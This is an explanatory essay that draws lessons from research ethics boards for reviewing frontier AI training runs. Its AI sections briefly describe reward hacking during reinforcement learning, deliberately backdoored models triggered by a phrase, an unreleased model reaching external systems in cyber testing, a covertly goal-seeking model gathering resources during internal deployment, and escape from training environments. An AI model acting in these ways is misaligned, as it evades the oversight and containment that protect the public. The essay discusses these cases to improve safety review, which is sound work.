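# Lessons from research ethics boards for reviewing frontier AI training runs

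## What does a research ethics board do, and what would reviewing a training run involve?

A research ethics board is a committee that must approve a study on people before the study starts. It is called an institutional review board (IRB) in American law and a research ethics committee in Britain and much of Europe. These boards have existed for about half a century, and researchers have studied their decisions, delays and failures. The companies that build the most capable AI models now face a similar decision about whether to start, continue or halt an experiment whose harms nobody can fully foresee. In 2026, some of them began to require a written safety argument and senior approval before a large training run continues.

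### Where ethics boards came from

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study with the Tuskegee Institute to record the natural course of syphilis in hundreds of African American men. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943. The researchers did not offer it to the infected men until the Associated Press exposed the study in 1972, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Two years later, Congress passed the National Research Act, which required any institution that applied for health department money for research on people to set up a review board.

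The Act also created a national commission, which published the Belmont Report in 1979. The Belmont Report bases research ethics on three principles: respect for persons (people decide for themselves whether to take part, and those less able to decide get extra protection), beneficence (researchers minimise harm and maximise benefit) and justice (no group bears the burdens of research merely because it is easy to recruit or manipulate). In 1991 the health department and 15 other federal bodies issued a shared regulation based on these principles, the Common Rule, which they revised heavily in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)*, 2026).

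The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or support. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them. Some research falls outside both, and GAO gives the example of privately funded research on a new surgical technique.

### One protocol, from submission to follow-up

Suppose a doctor at a university hospital has a federal grant to test an experimental migraine drug on 200 patients. Before any patient may enrol, the doctor writes a protocol, which sets out whom the study will recruit and what will happen to them, and sends it to the university's board with the consent form.

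The study's level of risk then determines what kind of review it gets. Some research is exempt from ordinary review, such as anonymous surveys, comparisons of normal teaching methods and food tasting. Other studies qualify for expedited review, in which the chair or an experienced member can decide without a meeting. To qualify, a study must fall into a published category and pose no more than minimal risk. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines minimal risk as harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. An expedited reviewer can approve a study or ask for changes, but only the full board can refuse it.

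The migraine drug is experimental, so the trial goes to the full board. More than half the members must attend, including at least one non-scientist, and approval takes a majority of those present. Under section 46.111 of the rule, they must find that the trial meets all of these conditions:

- The design minimises risk, avoids needless exposure to it and, where appropriate, uses procedures the patients would undergo anyway.
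- The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge.
- The selection of participants is fair.
- The researchers will seek informed consent from each participant or a legal representative.
- They will document that consent, unless the board has grounds to waive the paperwork.
- Where appropriate, they will monitor the data as it comes in, to keep participants safe.
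- Where appropriate, they will protect privacy and confidentiality.
- People who are open to pressure, such as children and prisoners, get additional safeguards.

A reader can check several of these against the documents, but weighing risk against benefit takes judgment. The rule contains no number, scale or method for deciding when a risk is "reasonable", and members are supposed to leave aside the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge. Two boards can therefore read the same protocol and honestly disagree. The Justice Department's version of the criteria, in the eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, was still in force in July 2026. However, *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (Gill, 2026) reports an official notice that the health department is preparing to revise the Common Rule.

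The board can approve the protocol, refuse it, or say what changes it would need for approval. For the migraine trial, members might ask for an extra blood test or plainer wording in the consent form. If they refuse, they must give written reasons, and the doctor may respond. University officials can block a study the board has approved, but they cannot let one go ahead without its approval.

After approving a trial like this one, the board re-examines it at least once a year, and more often if the risk warrants it. The doctor may not change the protocol without the board's agreement, except to remove an immediate hazard to a participant. Unanticipated problems that put people at risk must be reported promptly to the board, the university and the government, and the board can suspend or end a study after unexpected serious harm. The board may also send someone to observe the research, but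 it routinely gets its information from the researchers.

### Who sits on a board, and who pays

A board needs at least five members of varied backgrounds. They must include at least one member with mainly scientific concerns, one with mainly non-scientific concerns, and one with no tie to the institution. The rule does not prevent one person from filling the last two roles, so four members of a five-person board may be scientists employed by the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a study must stay out of its review, except to answer questions. Outside experts can advise but not vote.

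GAO counted about 2,300 American boards that review federally regulated research. About 56% were at universities, and most of the others belonged to hospitals, government agencies or other organisations that do research. Most members of these local boards are volunteers with other jobs. Only 2% were independent boards, usually called commercial boards, which are not affiliated with organisations that conduct or sponsor research. Commercial boards often pay their members and meet at least weekly. Their share of drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, though pandemic restrictions at universities and hospitals may have inflated the 2021 figure.

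University and commercial boards are funded differently. Michigan State University's board charges fees only for industry trials, not for government-funded, internally funded or unfunded research, according to *HRPP IRB Fees for Industry Sponsored Clinical Trials* (2025). Stanford University's *Industry Fees for IRB Review* lists a fee of $3,500 for the initial review of an industry trial and $1,500 for each annual review. Commercial boards typically charge the sponsor directly, as UCSD's *IRB Review Fees* explains. Some policymakers worry that this rewards volume over care. Universities also have an interest in seeing their researchers' grants go ahead.

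Either kind of board can act as the single reviewer for a study with many sites. A trial at 30 hospitals might once have gone before 30 local boards. Since January 2020, American institutions in federally supported multi-site research have generally had to rely on one board for all of a study's American sites. In *Requiring a Single IRB for Cooperative Research in the Revised Common Rule*, Dove (2019) cites an analysis in which 60% of public comments on the plan opposed it. Critics feared the loss of local knowledge and clear accountability. Dove accepts several of their points but supports the change, citing evidence that repeated reviews gave participants no additional protection. Britain had already made one board's opinion valid nationwide in 2004. For trials that fall only under the FDA's rules, a single-board requirement was still only a potential rulemaking in July 2026, according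 to Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026).

### What happens in a frontier training run

This system of review does not cover a typical AI training run. The Common Rule applies to federally backed research on "human subjects", meaning living people about whom a researcher obtains information. A company that trains a model on existing text with its own money will usually meet neither condition. Ethics review in AI research occurs where people take part in experiments, but it is limited even there. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to screen papers from two large AI conferences and found that about 26% of those with human participants reported independent ethical review.

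A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models. It uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to improve its predictions. Reinforcement learning usually follows. In this stage the model writes and runs code, uses other tools and works through long tasks, and a grading program or another model scores the results. The algorithm then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, including behaviour that scored well in ways the designers never intended. During training, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so they can test a partly trained model or go back to an earlier one.

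Nobody can tell from a training plan what abilities the finished model will have, so a single decision at the start is a weak safeguard. A company has at least five points at which it can make a decision.

| Decision point | What reviewers can know by then | What a refusal prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Before the start | The plan, the safeguards, results from earlier or smaller models | The whole run |
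| At a checkpoint | Tests of the half-trained model and logs of its behaviour | Further training |
| After an alarm | A specific incident, often only partly explained | A repeat while staff investigate |
| Before staff use the model | Tests of the finished or nearly finished model | Damage to or through the company's own systems |
| Before release | All of the above, plus experience from internal use | Harm through outside users |

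OpenAI decided to pause at several of these points in the summer of 2026, each time before any release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused staff access to a model for long-running tasks after seeing failures that its existing tests had missed, then restored limited access once it had added monitoring. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold at the time, according to the company's statement in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*.

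### Which experiments would need review

Researchers at an AI company start small training jobs all the time, so a committee that had to review every computation would soon be overwhelmed. Review of AI therefore needs its own sorting step. The candidates for full review are risky model experiments, meaning training runs, tests or internal uses of a model that could cause serious harm before any public release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* illustrates the kinds of harm involved, with risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control.

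Large reinforcement learning runs qualify for review because the model already acts during training, often with tools, and its abilities may grow between checks. An error in isolating the training environment can give the model access to real systems.

Testers deliberately take a similar risk when they try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities. To learn whether a model could break into a computer network, they may remove its refusals, give it hacking tools and let it try. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased model reached external systems during OpenAI's internal cyber testing.

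Researchers also deliberately train models to misbehave. They might train a model to write flawed code whenever a certain phrase appears, then check whether their detection methods find the behavior. This is close to routine with a small model in a sealed environment but riskier with a frontier model that has network access, so a sorting rule has to be based on the model and the setting as well as the topic.

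Internal use is the easiest of these to overlook because, to staff, it resembles ordinary office work. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to its developer. They are concerned that developers will use their most advanced models first for AI research, with privileged access. A model that covertly pursued its own goals could then gather resources inside the organisation before anyone outside knew it existed.

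The reviewers of such an experiment would read a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based written argument that an activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. The protocol an ethics board reads mainly describes what researchers will do, whereas a safety case has to establish a claim. For a reinforcement learning run, the main claim might be that the model cannot do serious damage during training. Narrower claims would support it, for instance that the training environment has no route to the internet, that monitors would notice an attempt to open one, and that staff could halt the run within minutes. Each needs its own evidence, such as the results of a deliberate attack on the environment, the monitors' detection rate on planted examples, and a timed shutdown drill. Reviewers can challenge any step in the argument. They can also ask whether the setting has changed, because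 an argument that assumes no internet access no longer holds once someone adds a browsing tool.

### The costs of a review

Reviewers can make two kinds of mistake, and review takes time even when they are right. A false approval allows a study or training run that they should have stopped or changed, while a false refusal stops or weakens one that was acceptable as proposed. Weakening counts as a false refusal because an experiment may no longer be able to answer its question if a board insists on fewer patients or a company insists on a shorter run.

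Delays affect good proposals as well as bad ones. The US health department's *Operation TrialBlazer* estimates that board approval, contract negotiation and other requirements can add up to 13 months before a trial enrols its first patient. That figure doesn't separate the delay caused by boards from the rest.

A little algebra shows how the costs trade off. Let p be the share of proposals that are unacceptable, c the share of those that reviewers catch, and r the share of sound proposals that they wrongly stop. Let H be the net harm from one bad run, B the benefit lost with one sound run, and D the cost of delay per proposal. Compared with no review at all, review is worth having when

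p × c × H > (1 − p) × r × B + D.

Suppose 2 proposals in 100 are unacceptable, and reviewers catch one of the two but also stop 5 of the 98 sound ones. Review is then worthwhile if H is greater than 5B + 100D. Even a fairly accurate committee can fail that test when the worst outcome is mild, while a mediocre one can pass when the worst outcome is catastrophic. But if the committee catches nothing, c is zero, so the left side is zero however large H is, and the delay has prevented no harm.

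The harm from a false approval is easier to see than the harm from a false refusal. A false approval can lead to an injury that people can identify, but when a board wrongly refuses a study, nobody develops the treatment and patients never learn what they missed. Ethics board members who expect blame only for what they approve therefore have a reason to refuse or stall. An AI company's managers have the opposite incentive, because the company itself bears the delay and the lost benefit, while much of the harm from a bad run could fall on other people.

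## Do different boards reach the same decision on the same study?

False approvals and false refusals are hard to measure because normally only one board rules on a protocol, and nobody learns what a second board would have decided. Studies at many sites are the exception. Before the move to single review, some teams that had to apply to dozens of boards kept the replies and counted them. In *Variability in Local IRB Regulation*, the law professor Christopher Robertson calls these trials natural experiments "with real stakes".

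### One protocol, many boards

McWilliams, Hoover-Fong and colleagues (2003), in *Problematic variation in local institutional review of a multicenter genetic epidemiology study*, examined how local boards reviewed a genetic study of cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that damages the lungs. They sent seven questions to the 42 American care centres taking part and asked for copies of the consent forms and the boards' letters. Thirty-one centres replied. Their boards rated the study's risk anywhere from minimal to high. Seven gave it expedited review and 24 sent it to the full board. The number of consents they required ranged from one to four. Ten did not require assent, a child's own agreement to take part.

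Green and colleagues (2006), whose account Robertson quotes, sought approval for an observational study at 43 US Department of Veterans Affairs medical centres. They had designed it to qualify for expedited review. Ten boards agreed that it did, 31 required full review, one exempted it (wrongly, according to Green's team) and one rejected it as too risky. Twenty-three demanded consent-form sections that did not apply to the study. Twelve asked for changes that would have directly increased the risk to participants, and two of them refused to drop the request. About three-quarters of the sites required at least one resubmission, and at least one required six. The team spent 4,680 staff hours on the process, more than two years of work for one full-time employee.

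Petersen and colleagues (2012) had a similar experience at 17 Veterans Affairs sites. They wanted to test whether doctors follow the guidelines for treating high blood pressure more closely when paid a bonus for it. Fourteen boards eventually approved the study as minimal risk, one of them through expedited review. Another board refused because "the potential risk to hypertensive patients is too great to justify their involvement". Laura Petersen, who led the study, said in *Quality improvement study hampered by IRB concerns* (Relias Media) that she could not see how a long-established guideline would endanger anyone. The board that refused had earlier insisted on individual notices to patients, even though the research subjects were the doctors and their institutions. The researchers feared that these notices would bias the results and might breach the doctors' confidentiality.

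Those last two studies posed little danger to anyone. Silverman and colleagues (2001), in *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions*, looked at a trial with much more at stake, which compared two ways of ventilating patients with acute lung injury. All 16 boards they contacted supplied their approved consent forms. One board had waived consent, five allowed consent by telephone, and three allowed the researchers to enrol prisoners. Only three of the 16 forms contained all the basic elements that federal regulations require. Six lacked one element, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four.

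The largest European case is CENTER-TBI, an observational study of traumatic brain injury. For *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*, Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020) collected the paperwork from 66 centres in 18 countries. No submission was rejected. Reviewers in 14 countries classed the study as observational, those in France and Hungary classed it as interventional, and those in the Netherlands and Serbia classed it as a mixture of the two. The first approval took one round of review in eight countries, two rounds in six and three rounds in four. The title's figure of 66 overstates the number of separate decisions, because a single approval covered every centre in the country in Denmark, Finland, France, Norway and Sweden. Those five approvals covered 16 of the 66 centres.

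*Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) describes an American project in which nurses at 14 hospitals noted everyday operational failures on pocket cards. The coordinating centre in San Antonio obtained its own board's approval, then sent every hospital a kit with the protocol, a model application and a model consent form. One hospital accepted the San Antonio decision. Boards for the other 13 reviewed the project themselves, and all of them approved it without asking for a revision. Patel and colleagues credit both the kit and the mild nature of the study. Every board that approved Petersen's study also considered it minimal risk, but it involved paying doctors, which some boards found objectionable in itself, so the kit does not fully explain why the two studies fared differently.

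### How much disagreement is that?

A simple way to compare these cases is to ask how often two reviewers, picked at random, would differ. Take the 31 cystic fibrosis boards. The two differ if the first is among the 7 that chose expedited review and the second among the 24 that chose full review, or the other way round. The chance is

2 × 7 × 24 / (31 × 30) = 0.36.

The same calculation for the other studies gives the figures below. For Petersen's study, it covers only the boards that approved.

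| Study | How the reviewers split | Chance that two of them differ |
|---|---|---|
| Cystic fibrosis genetics | 7 expedited, 24 full | 36% |
| Green's observational study | 1 exempt, 10 expedited, 31 full, 1 rejection | 44% |
| Petersen's bonuses for doctors | 1 expedited, 13 other | 14% |
| Nurses' pocket cards | 11 expedited, 2 full | 28% |
| CENTER-TBI (by country) | 14 observational, 2 interventional, 2 with different mixed labels | 40% |

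Even in the study that went smoothly, the 28% figure shows that boards disagreed on how closely to review it. The San Antonio kit may have prevented resubmissions, but it did not resolve that disagreement. *IRB differences hamper multicenter trials* describes a survey of 68 hospitals with a similar result. Most boards gave the same study expedited review, 17% wanted full-board review, and others exempted it.

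These numbers measure how boards sort and label studies, and boards disagree much less often about whether a study may go ahead. In Green's study, one of 43 boards refused approval, so two boards picked at random would reach opposite verdicts less than 5% of the time. None of the CENTER-TBI submissions were rejected, and every hospital in the pocket-card study got its approval. Much of the friction is over wording. When Ravina and colleagues (2010) took a drug trial to 52 sites, according to Robertson, the trial's staff spent most of the time on boards that wanted their own standard text in the consent form.

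Boards rarely refuse a study outright, which makes the worst accounts of inconsistent review less alarming. Those accounts are also a biased sample. The people who count boards' disagreements are usually applicants, and an applicant who has resubmitted a form six times has more reason to write an article than one whose study was approved easily. Robertson remarks that the leading journal of every medical specialty seems to have one of these papers. The literature is therefore more likely to exaggerate how often boards disagree than to understate it.

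However, counting only final decisions hides some disagreement. A board that dislikes a protocol rarely needs to refuse it, because it can keep asking for changes. In CENTER-TBI, applicants answered questions until each board was satisfied, and a study that passes on the third attempt is counted as "approved" just like one that passes on the first. Applicants can also give up. Petersen's study lost three of its 17 sites before it began, and the remaining sites were more likely to be academic centres and specialist hospitals, although Petersen had wanted results that would also hold for rural and community hospitals.

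### Which differences are mistakes?

Two boards can disagree about a study without either being wrong. The CENTER-TBI protocol included extra blood samples, follow-up questionnaires for up to two years and, at some sites, additional brain scans. Timmers and colleagues suggest that reviewers classed the study differently because they disagreed about whether these procedures were standard care. If hospitals in one country routinely scan such patients again and hospitals in another do not, the same protocol adds more to patients' usual care in the second country, and a local board is well placed to notice that.

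Differences between boards are harder to dismiss when they might reflect local values. The Common Rule leaves boards to judge which risks are "reasonable", and communities might weigh risk against benefit differently. Robertson is sceptical of this defence, asking whether people in Idaho are more susceptible to risk than people in Arizona. He also points out that boards can be useful policy experiments, as American states are said to be, only if someone can see what each board does and whether it works. His own experience doesn't suggest much deliberate experimenting. When he moved to the University of Arizona, he learned that he could no longer tell people how much he proposed to pay them for taking part, which his previous board had allowed for years. On another policy question, he found that some universities forbid what others require, though almost nobody in the ethics literature defends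 either extreme.

Other differences are plainly errors, because the standard is written down. Federal rules list the elements a consent form must have, so local values don't excuse the 13 of Silverman's 16 boards that approved a form that lacked required elements. The 23 boards that made Green's team add inapplicable sections were also wrong, if Green describes the sections fairly. The boards that asked for riskier procedures erred too, because the review was meant to reduce risk.

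Of the 31 boards that reviewed the cystic fibrosis study, 7 (23%) expedited it and 24 (77%) held a full meeting. If the study posed more than minimal risk, it needed the full board, and the 7 were wrong to expedite it. If it posed only minimal risk and fitted a published category, expedited review was enough, and the 24 held a meeting they could have avoided. So if there was one right answer, at least 7 boards missed it, and possibly 24 did. Holding an unnecessary full meeting is a much milder error, because the Common Rule allows a board to expedite a minimal-risk study but does not oblige it to. The differences in how boards rated the risk itself are harder to excuse. Centres can differ in their patients and staff, but it is difficult to think of a local fact that would make the same genetic study minimal risk at one cystic fibrosis clinic and high risk at another.

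Nobody seems to know why boards differ as much as they do. Petersen blames inexperience with her type of study and suggests that boards consult statisticians and health services researchers. Robertson points to the staff who make the first decision about a study's route, who may be former nurses, ministers or lawyers and have no common training. He would like default rules that a board could depart from only deliberately. Both explanations are plausible, but Petersen and Robertson didn't test them.

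### Agreement is weak evidence of being right

If boards disagree about a study for which there is one right decision, at least one of them is wrong. But boards can also agree on the wrong decision, so more agreement wouldn't by itself show that their decisions had improved.

Suppose a protocol has a serious flaw, and each board has a chance q of catching it, independently of the others. Two boards agree if both catch it or both miss it, which happens with probability

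q² + (1 − q)².

If two boards each independently reach the correct decision with probability q, they agree 82% of the time whether q is 0.9 or 0.1. An observer who knows only the agreement rate therefore cannot distinguish excellent boards from terrible ones.

Real boards are not independent, which makes matters worse. They apply the same regulation, read the same documents and get most of their information from the researchers, so if the protocol leaves out a hazard, they are all likely to miss it. The San Antonio kit shows how agreement can come from a shared source. Every hospital received the same ready-made answers to the application form, which a board in San Antonio had already approved. This was harmless in a study of pocket cards, but if one of the answers had been wrong, 14 hospitals would have received the same error, and their unanimous approval would still have looked reassuring.

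Single review has a similar limitation. When one board decides for every site, there is no visible disagreement, but the board's judgment may be no better. Suppose 23% of boards would put a certain study on the wrong route. If 31 sites each use a separate board, about 7 sites get the wrong decision. If one board picked at random from the same pool decides for all 31, there is a 77% chance that every site gets the right decision and a 23% chance that every site gets the wrong one. The expected number of errors is the same. Single review shouldn't get credit for consistency alone, but it can still be worth having because it saves a great deal of duplicated work and lets a country concentrate its expertise in fewer boards.

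These multi-site studies measure how consistent boards are. None of them planted a known flaw in a protocol to see which boards would catch it, so a reader can infer only a minimum error rate from them.

### Do experts agree about AI safety research?

No one has published a comparable experiment in which many panels judged the same training run. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It studied whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, which first required measuring how well human experts agree with each other.

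Baig and colleagues used an AI model to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, working alone. The four then split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. Baig and colleagues could therefore check one researcher's preferences against those of the two people in the other pair, who had not heard that researcher's discussion.

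The researchers' preferences matched 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after it, while coin tosses would match 50% of the time. The match rate was clearly above chance, at 68%, only for judgments that a researcher still held with "strong" confidence after the discussion. Those made up 65 of the 353 comparisons.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other experts agree with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time. A more conventional comparison, possible for only 50 of the pairs, gives 83%. Both figures cover only cases that somebody already found clear-cut, while a review panel also has to decide the others.

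Baig and colleagues used recordings of the discussions to sort the disagreements by cause, which helps separate error from legitimate judgment. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one of them did not know about relevant earlier work. So careful reading, clearer writing or a better literature search could fix about a third of the disagreements. Another 21% came from different views about how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility, which is closer to a difference in values. The largest group, 23%, came from different empirical expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave. One researcher may well be right and the other wrong about these, but neither can prove it yet.

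There are good reasons not to read too much into this. The researchers were choosing the better of two research ideas, not deciding whether an experiment was safe. They sometimes scored work outside their specialty. They also had only 90 minutes for each batch of 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and one commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that they had too few resources to form a considered opinion. Reviewers with a week and a full safety case should do better. But more time would help most with the misreadings and least with forecasts of how future systems will behave, and a safety case for a frontier training run depends heavily on those forecasts.

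AI models did no better than the people. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the chosen answer on 60% of the 92 pairs, and nearly all the others were close to chance. Some models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, which the human researchers had been told not to focus on. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so some of its errors may be fixable.

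Baig and colleagues report that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents in August 2026. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little. These results suggest that a company whose reviewers disagree would gain little by asking a model to break the tie.

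### What this means for a company's panel

An AI company with one review panel, like a university with one board, will look consistent in its decisions because nobody sees what another panel would have decided. The company could find out with little effort by giving some of its safety cases to two groups of reviewers who do not talk to each other and comparing their conclusions. Discussion within one panel cannot replace this comparison. In TASTE, people who had discussed a proposal were no closer to the other pair's view than before, except where they ended up very sure. A panel that reaches consensus through discussion may therefore feel more certain without being closer to what a second panel would decide. If members write down their own verdict and confidence before the meeting, the company at least has a record of how divided they were.

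Sorting deserves particular attention because ethics boards were so inconsistent at it. An experienced member still reads a study that a board wrongly expedites, but perhaps no independent person reads an experiment that an AI company wrongly sorts as routine. Questions with factual answers, such as whether the model can reach the internet or whether anyone has removed its refusals, would help more than "Is this minimal risk?", the kind of question to which 31 boards gave every possible answer.

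Some differences between companies' decisions are legitimate, as the CENTER-TBI differences were. If only one of two companies has a properly sealed training environment, their panels can reach opposite verdicts on similar runs and both be right. But local values are a much weaker justification for differences between companies than between hospitals. A hospital's board mainly decides what happens to that hospital's patients. If a model escapes from a training environment and attacks outside systems, the victims are the same people whichever company trained it, and they had no say in that company's tolerance for risk.

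For the same reason, refusing an AI training run protects fewer people than refusing a clinical trial. If 30 boards refuse a dangerous trial and one approves it, patients at 30 sites are protected from it. Now suppose five AI companies each propose a similar unsafe run, and each company's panel independently has an 80% chance of stopping it. The chance that all five runs are stopped is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so there is a 67% chance that at least one goes ahead. Each panel is fairly good, but the public's protection depends on the worst of the five decisions. The risk is higher still if a developer can pick its own reviewers.

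One advantage of having more reviewers is that any of them may spot something the rest have missed. Ethics boards have often wasted this advantage. Under the San Antonio centre's procedures, a change that one hospital's board demanded would have applied only at that hospital. AI companies that keep the reasons for their refusals private would have the same problem. One panel could find a flaw in a containment argument while four others approved runs that relied on it.

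## How much delay does ethics review cause, and when is it worth the wait?

Every extra reviewer, question and resubmission takes time, and some critics of ethics boards argue that patients die during the wait. The health department's 13-month estimate combines ethics review with everything else that holds up a trial, but a few studies have timed the steps separately.

### Where the days go

*A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) examined 807 trials of drugs and medical devices that boards at five University of California campuses approved in 2014. Although all five campuses work under the same university policies, the median time to approval was 58 days at three of them and 85 days at the other two. The slower campuses sent far more trials to side reviews, where separate offices check things like biosafety, radiation,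 or which procedures the public insurer Medicare will pay for. Half of their trials needed at least three side reviews, compared with 15% at the faster campuses.

Some boards were also slow themselves. Three of the 15 committees took a median of 57 days over their part of the review, twice as long as the other 12. *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board performance* (Fontanesi, Magit and colleagues, 2018) found that one slow committee at the San Diego campus took a median of 53 days over large commercial trials because its members were repeating the scientific review. The FDA had already examined these trials and the university could not alter their protocols, so the committee could at most have kept San Diego out of a trial. The university gave the chairs of its slowest committees more training and showed them their times, after which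 this committee was as fast as the others. According to the record of a 2020 workshop held by HHS, the US health department, the National Cancer Institute avoids this repetition by finishing its own scientific review first and giving the findings to its central board.

Researchers often blame the ethics board for delays that arise elsewhere. At a university in San Diego, a study cannot start until the university releases the consent form, which must tell patients what they might have to pay. Contract staff, billing staff and the board all have input on that passage, so a late contract delays the form. Side reviews held up the form for a median of 36 days after the board had approved the study. Caligiuri and colleagues cite earlier work on 218 cancer trials in which board approval took less than a quarter of the start-up time.

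In the study of nurses' pocket cards at 14 hospitals, the hospital teams took an average of 45 working days to submit their applications, the boards took 14 to approve them, and the teams took another 30 to start. The boards accounted for about 16% of the total. This was a favourable case for the boards, because the study was harmless, and Patel and colleagues had supplied a ready-made application and deliberately staggered the start dates. The 14 days also exclude the time teams spent preparing applications that only the boards needed, which was part of the 45 days. Patel and colleagues suspect that unclear rules slowed this preparation.

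Delay from resubmission is harder to attribute to either the committee or the researchers. In *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, Hunter (2015) cites figures showing that applications in New South Wales, Australia, spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012. The committee had the application for 45 of those days and the researchers had it for 32, presumably while they made changes. Whether those 32 days were wasted depends on whether the committee's questions were worth asking.

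Low-risk studies can wait longer for approval than risky ones. In San Diego, observational studies and reviews of old records took longer to approve than clinical trials, with a median of 104 days at the committee stage alone. Focus groups suggested that researchers had misunderstood the criteria and asked for exemptions or expedited review when their studies needed the full board. In addition, 63% of these applications described the study as a clinical trial. A fast track for low-risk work saves little time if applicants can't tell which studies qualify.

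Fear of punishment also causes delay. Undark's *Institutional Ethics Committees Move Too Slowly, Critics Say* (2024) describes a case from around 2000 in which a participant's father complained that a family history questionnaire had collected his genetic information without his consent. The government halted that study and more than a thousand others, some of which had little or nothing to do with genetics. Greg Koski, who took over the federal oversight office that year, wrote that such suspensions created "a climate of fear" and led boards to impede research without protecting participants any better.

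Delays like these are often fixable. At the California campuses, where directors received monthly reports on their cases, the median time to approval fell from 103 days in the first quarter of the study to 62 in the third. Part of that drop may not be real, because the sample excluded trials still awaiting approval at the end of 2014, and so left out the slowest of the later submissions.

It is also unclear whether the slower boards made better decisions. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, points out that review times are easy to compare, but judging a board's decisions requires some idea of what a good decision is. Caligiuri and colleagues did not try to measure the quality of decisions, so the faster campuses may have been efficient or just less careful.

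### Did moving to one board save time?

If several boards each take two months over the same trial, using one board should save time. The American evidence consists largely of interviews. *Stakeholder Reflections on Implementing the National Institutes of Health's Policy* (Corneli and McKenna, 2023) reports comments from researchers and administrators who had worked under the new single-board system. One investigator was glad to escape the "never-ending process" of passing amendments from board to board. An official said sites now started enrolling sooner because they could no longer negotiate much of the consent form.

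Others said the work had moved from the hospitals that rely on an outside board to the board that reviews for everyone. An administrator recalled a minimal-risk study in which 50 sites each wanted their own approval letters and consent templates. Some hospitals still carried out "shadow reviews" of studies that another board had approved. A study that needs a radiation safety check at 15 sites also still needs 15 checks. This last complaint fits the California figures well. If side reviews like these safety checks cause much of the delay, merging only the boards will leave much of it in place.

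Review times from before and after the change would help, but many boards are reluctant to let researchers study them. Klitzman's *When IRBs Say No to Participating* reports that only 20 of 49 single boards had agreed to be interviewed or observed. Just 7 of the 30 commercial boards had agreed, and the four largest had all declined. This is a serious gap because commercial boards review a great deal of drug research and have a reputation for speed. In comments collected by the blogger Scott Alexander, one clinical researcher said that start-up takes at least twice as long with a university's own board, often six months or more instead of three. That is one person's experience, and the researcher also said that commercial boards ask fewer questions.

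### Does the delay cost lives?

Joshua Pearce of Western University in Ontario thinks that delays from ethics review cause a great many deaths. In *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, Pearce (2026) argues that a board decides which risks are acceptable for dying patients although its members will not die if the study is late. Because deaths from waiting are harder to see than injuries in a trial, Pearce considers boards too cautious. Pearce would let terminally ill patients set their own threshold for joining experimental research and have the board ensure they are well informed.

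Most of Pearce's evidence is about drug regulators. It includes a 1973 analysis of the American law that required proof of a drug's effectiveness, and a finding that China approved new drugs for rare diseases a median of 1,004 days after the United States. Such delays may well have led to deaths, but they are not delays in ethics review. Pearce also claims, without citing a source, that for every life saved by keeping bad drugs off the market, thousands of people die for lack of good ones.

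The physician Simon Whitney has made a more direct attempt to count the deaths. Whitney's main example is ISIS-2, a heart attack trial that tested aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase and published its results in 1988. American hospitals gave patients a four-page consent form in the middle of the emergency. They enrolled about 12 people a month, according to Undark, while British hospitals, which had no long form, enrolled about 180. Whitney and the law professor Carl Schneider multiplied the number of eligible American patients a month by the reduction in mortality, the months of delay, and the share of patients who would have received the treatment:

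19,633 × 5.6% × 8 × 75% ≈ 6,600 lives.

(They published 6,538; the difference comes from rounding.)

Hunter objects that the eight months came from the consent requirement, not from waiting for approval, and that researchers ought to obtain consent even if no board makes them. This is a good objection to using ISIS-2 to measure how slow boards are, but it doesn't fully excuse the consent form, since a board could have accepted a much shorter one.

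Hunter also points out that delaying a failed trial causes no deaths, so a spectacular success gives a misleading picture of the harm from delay. Counting failed trials lowers the average number of deaths per trial, but not the total. If one trial in ten succeeds and delaying it causes 2,000 deaths, the average is only 200 per trial, but the total for all ten is still 2,000. A better objection to generalizing from ISIS-2 is that very few successful trials save as many people as it did.

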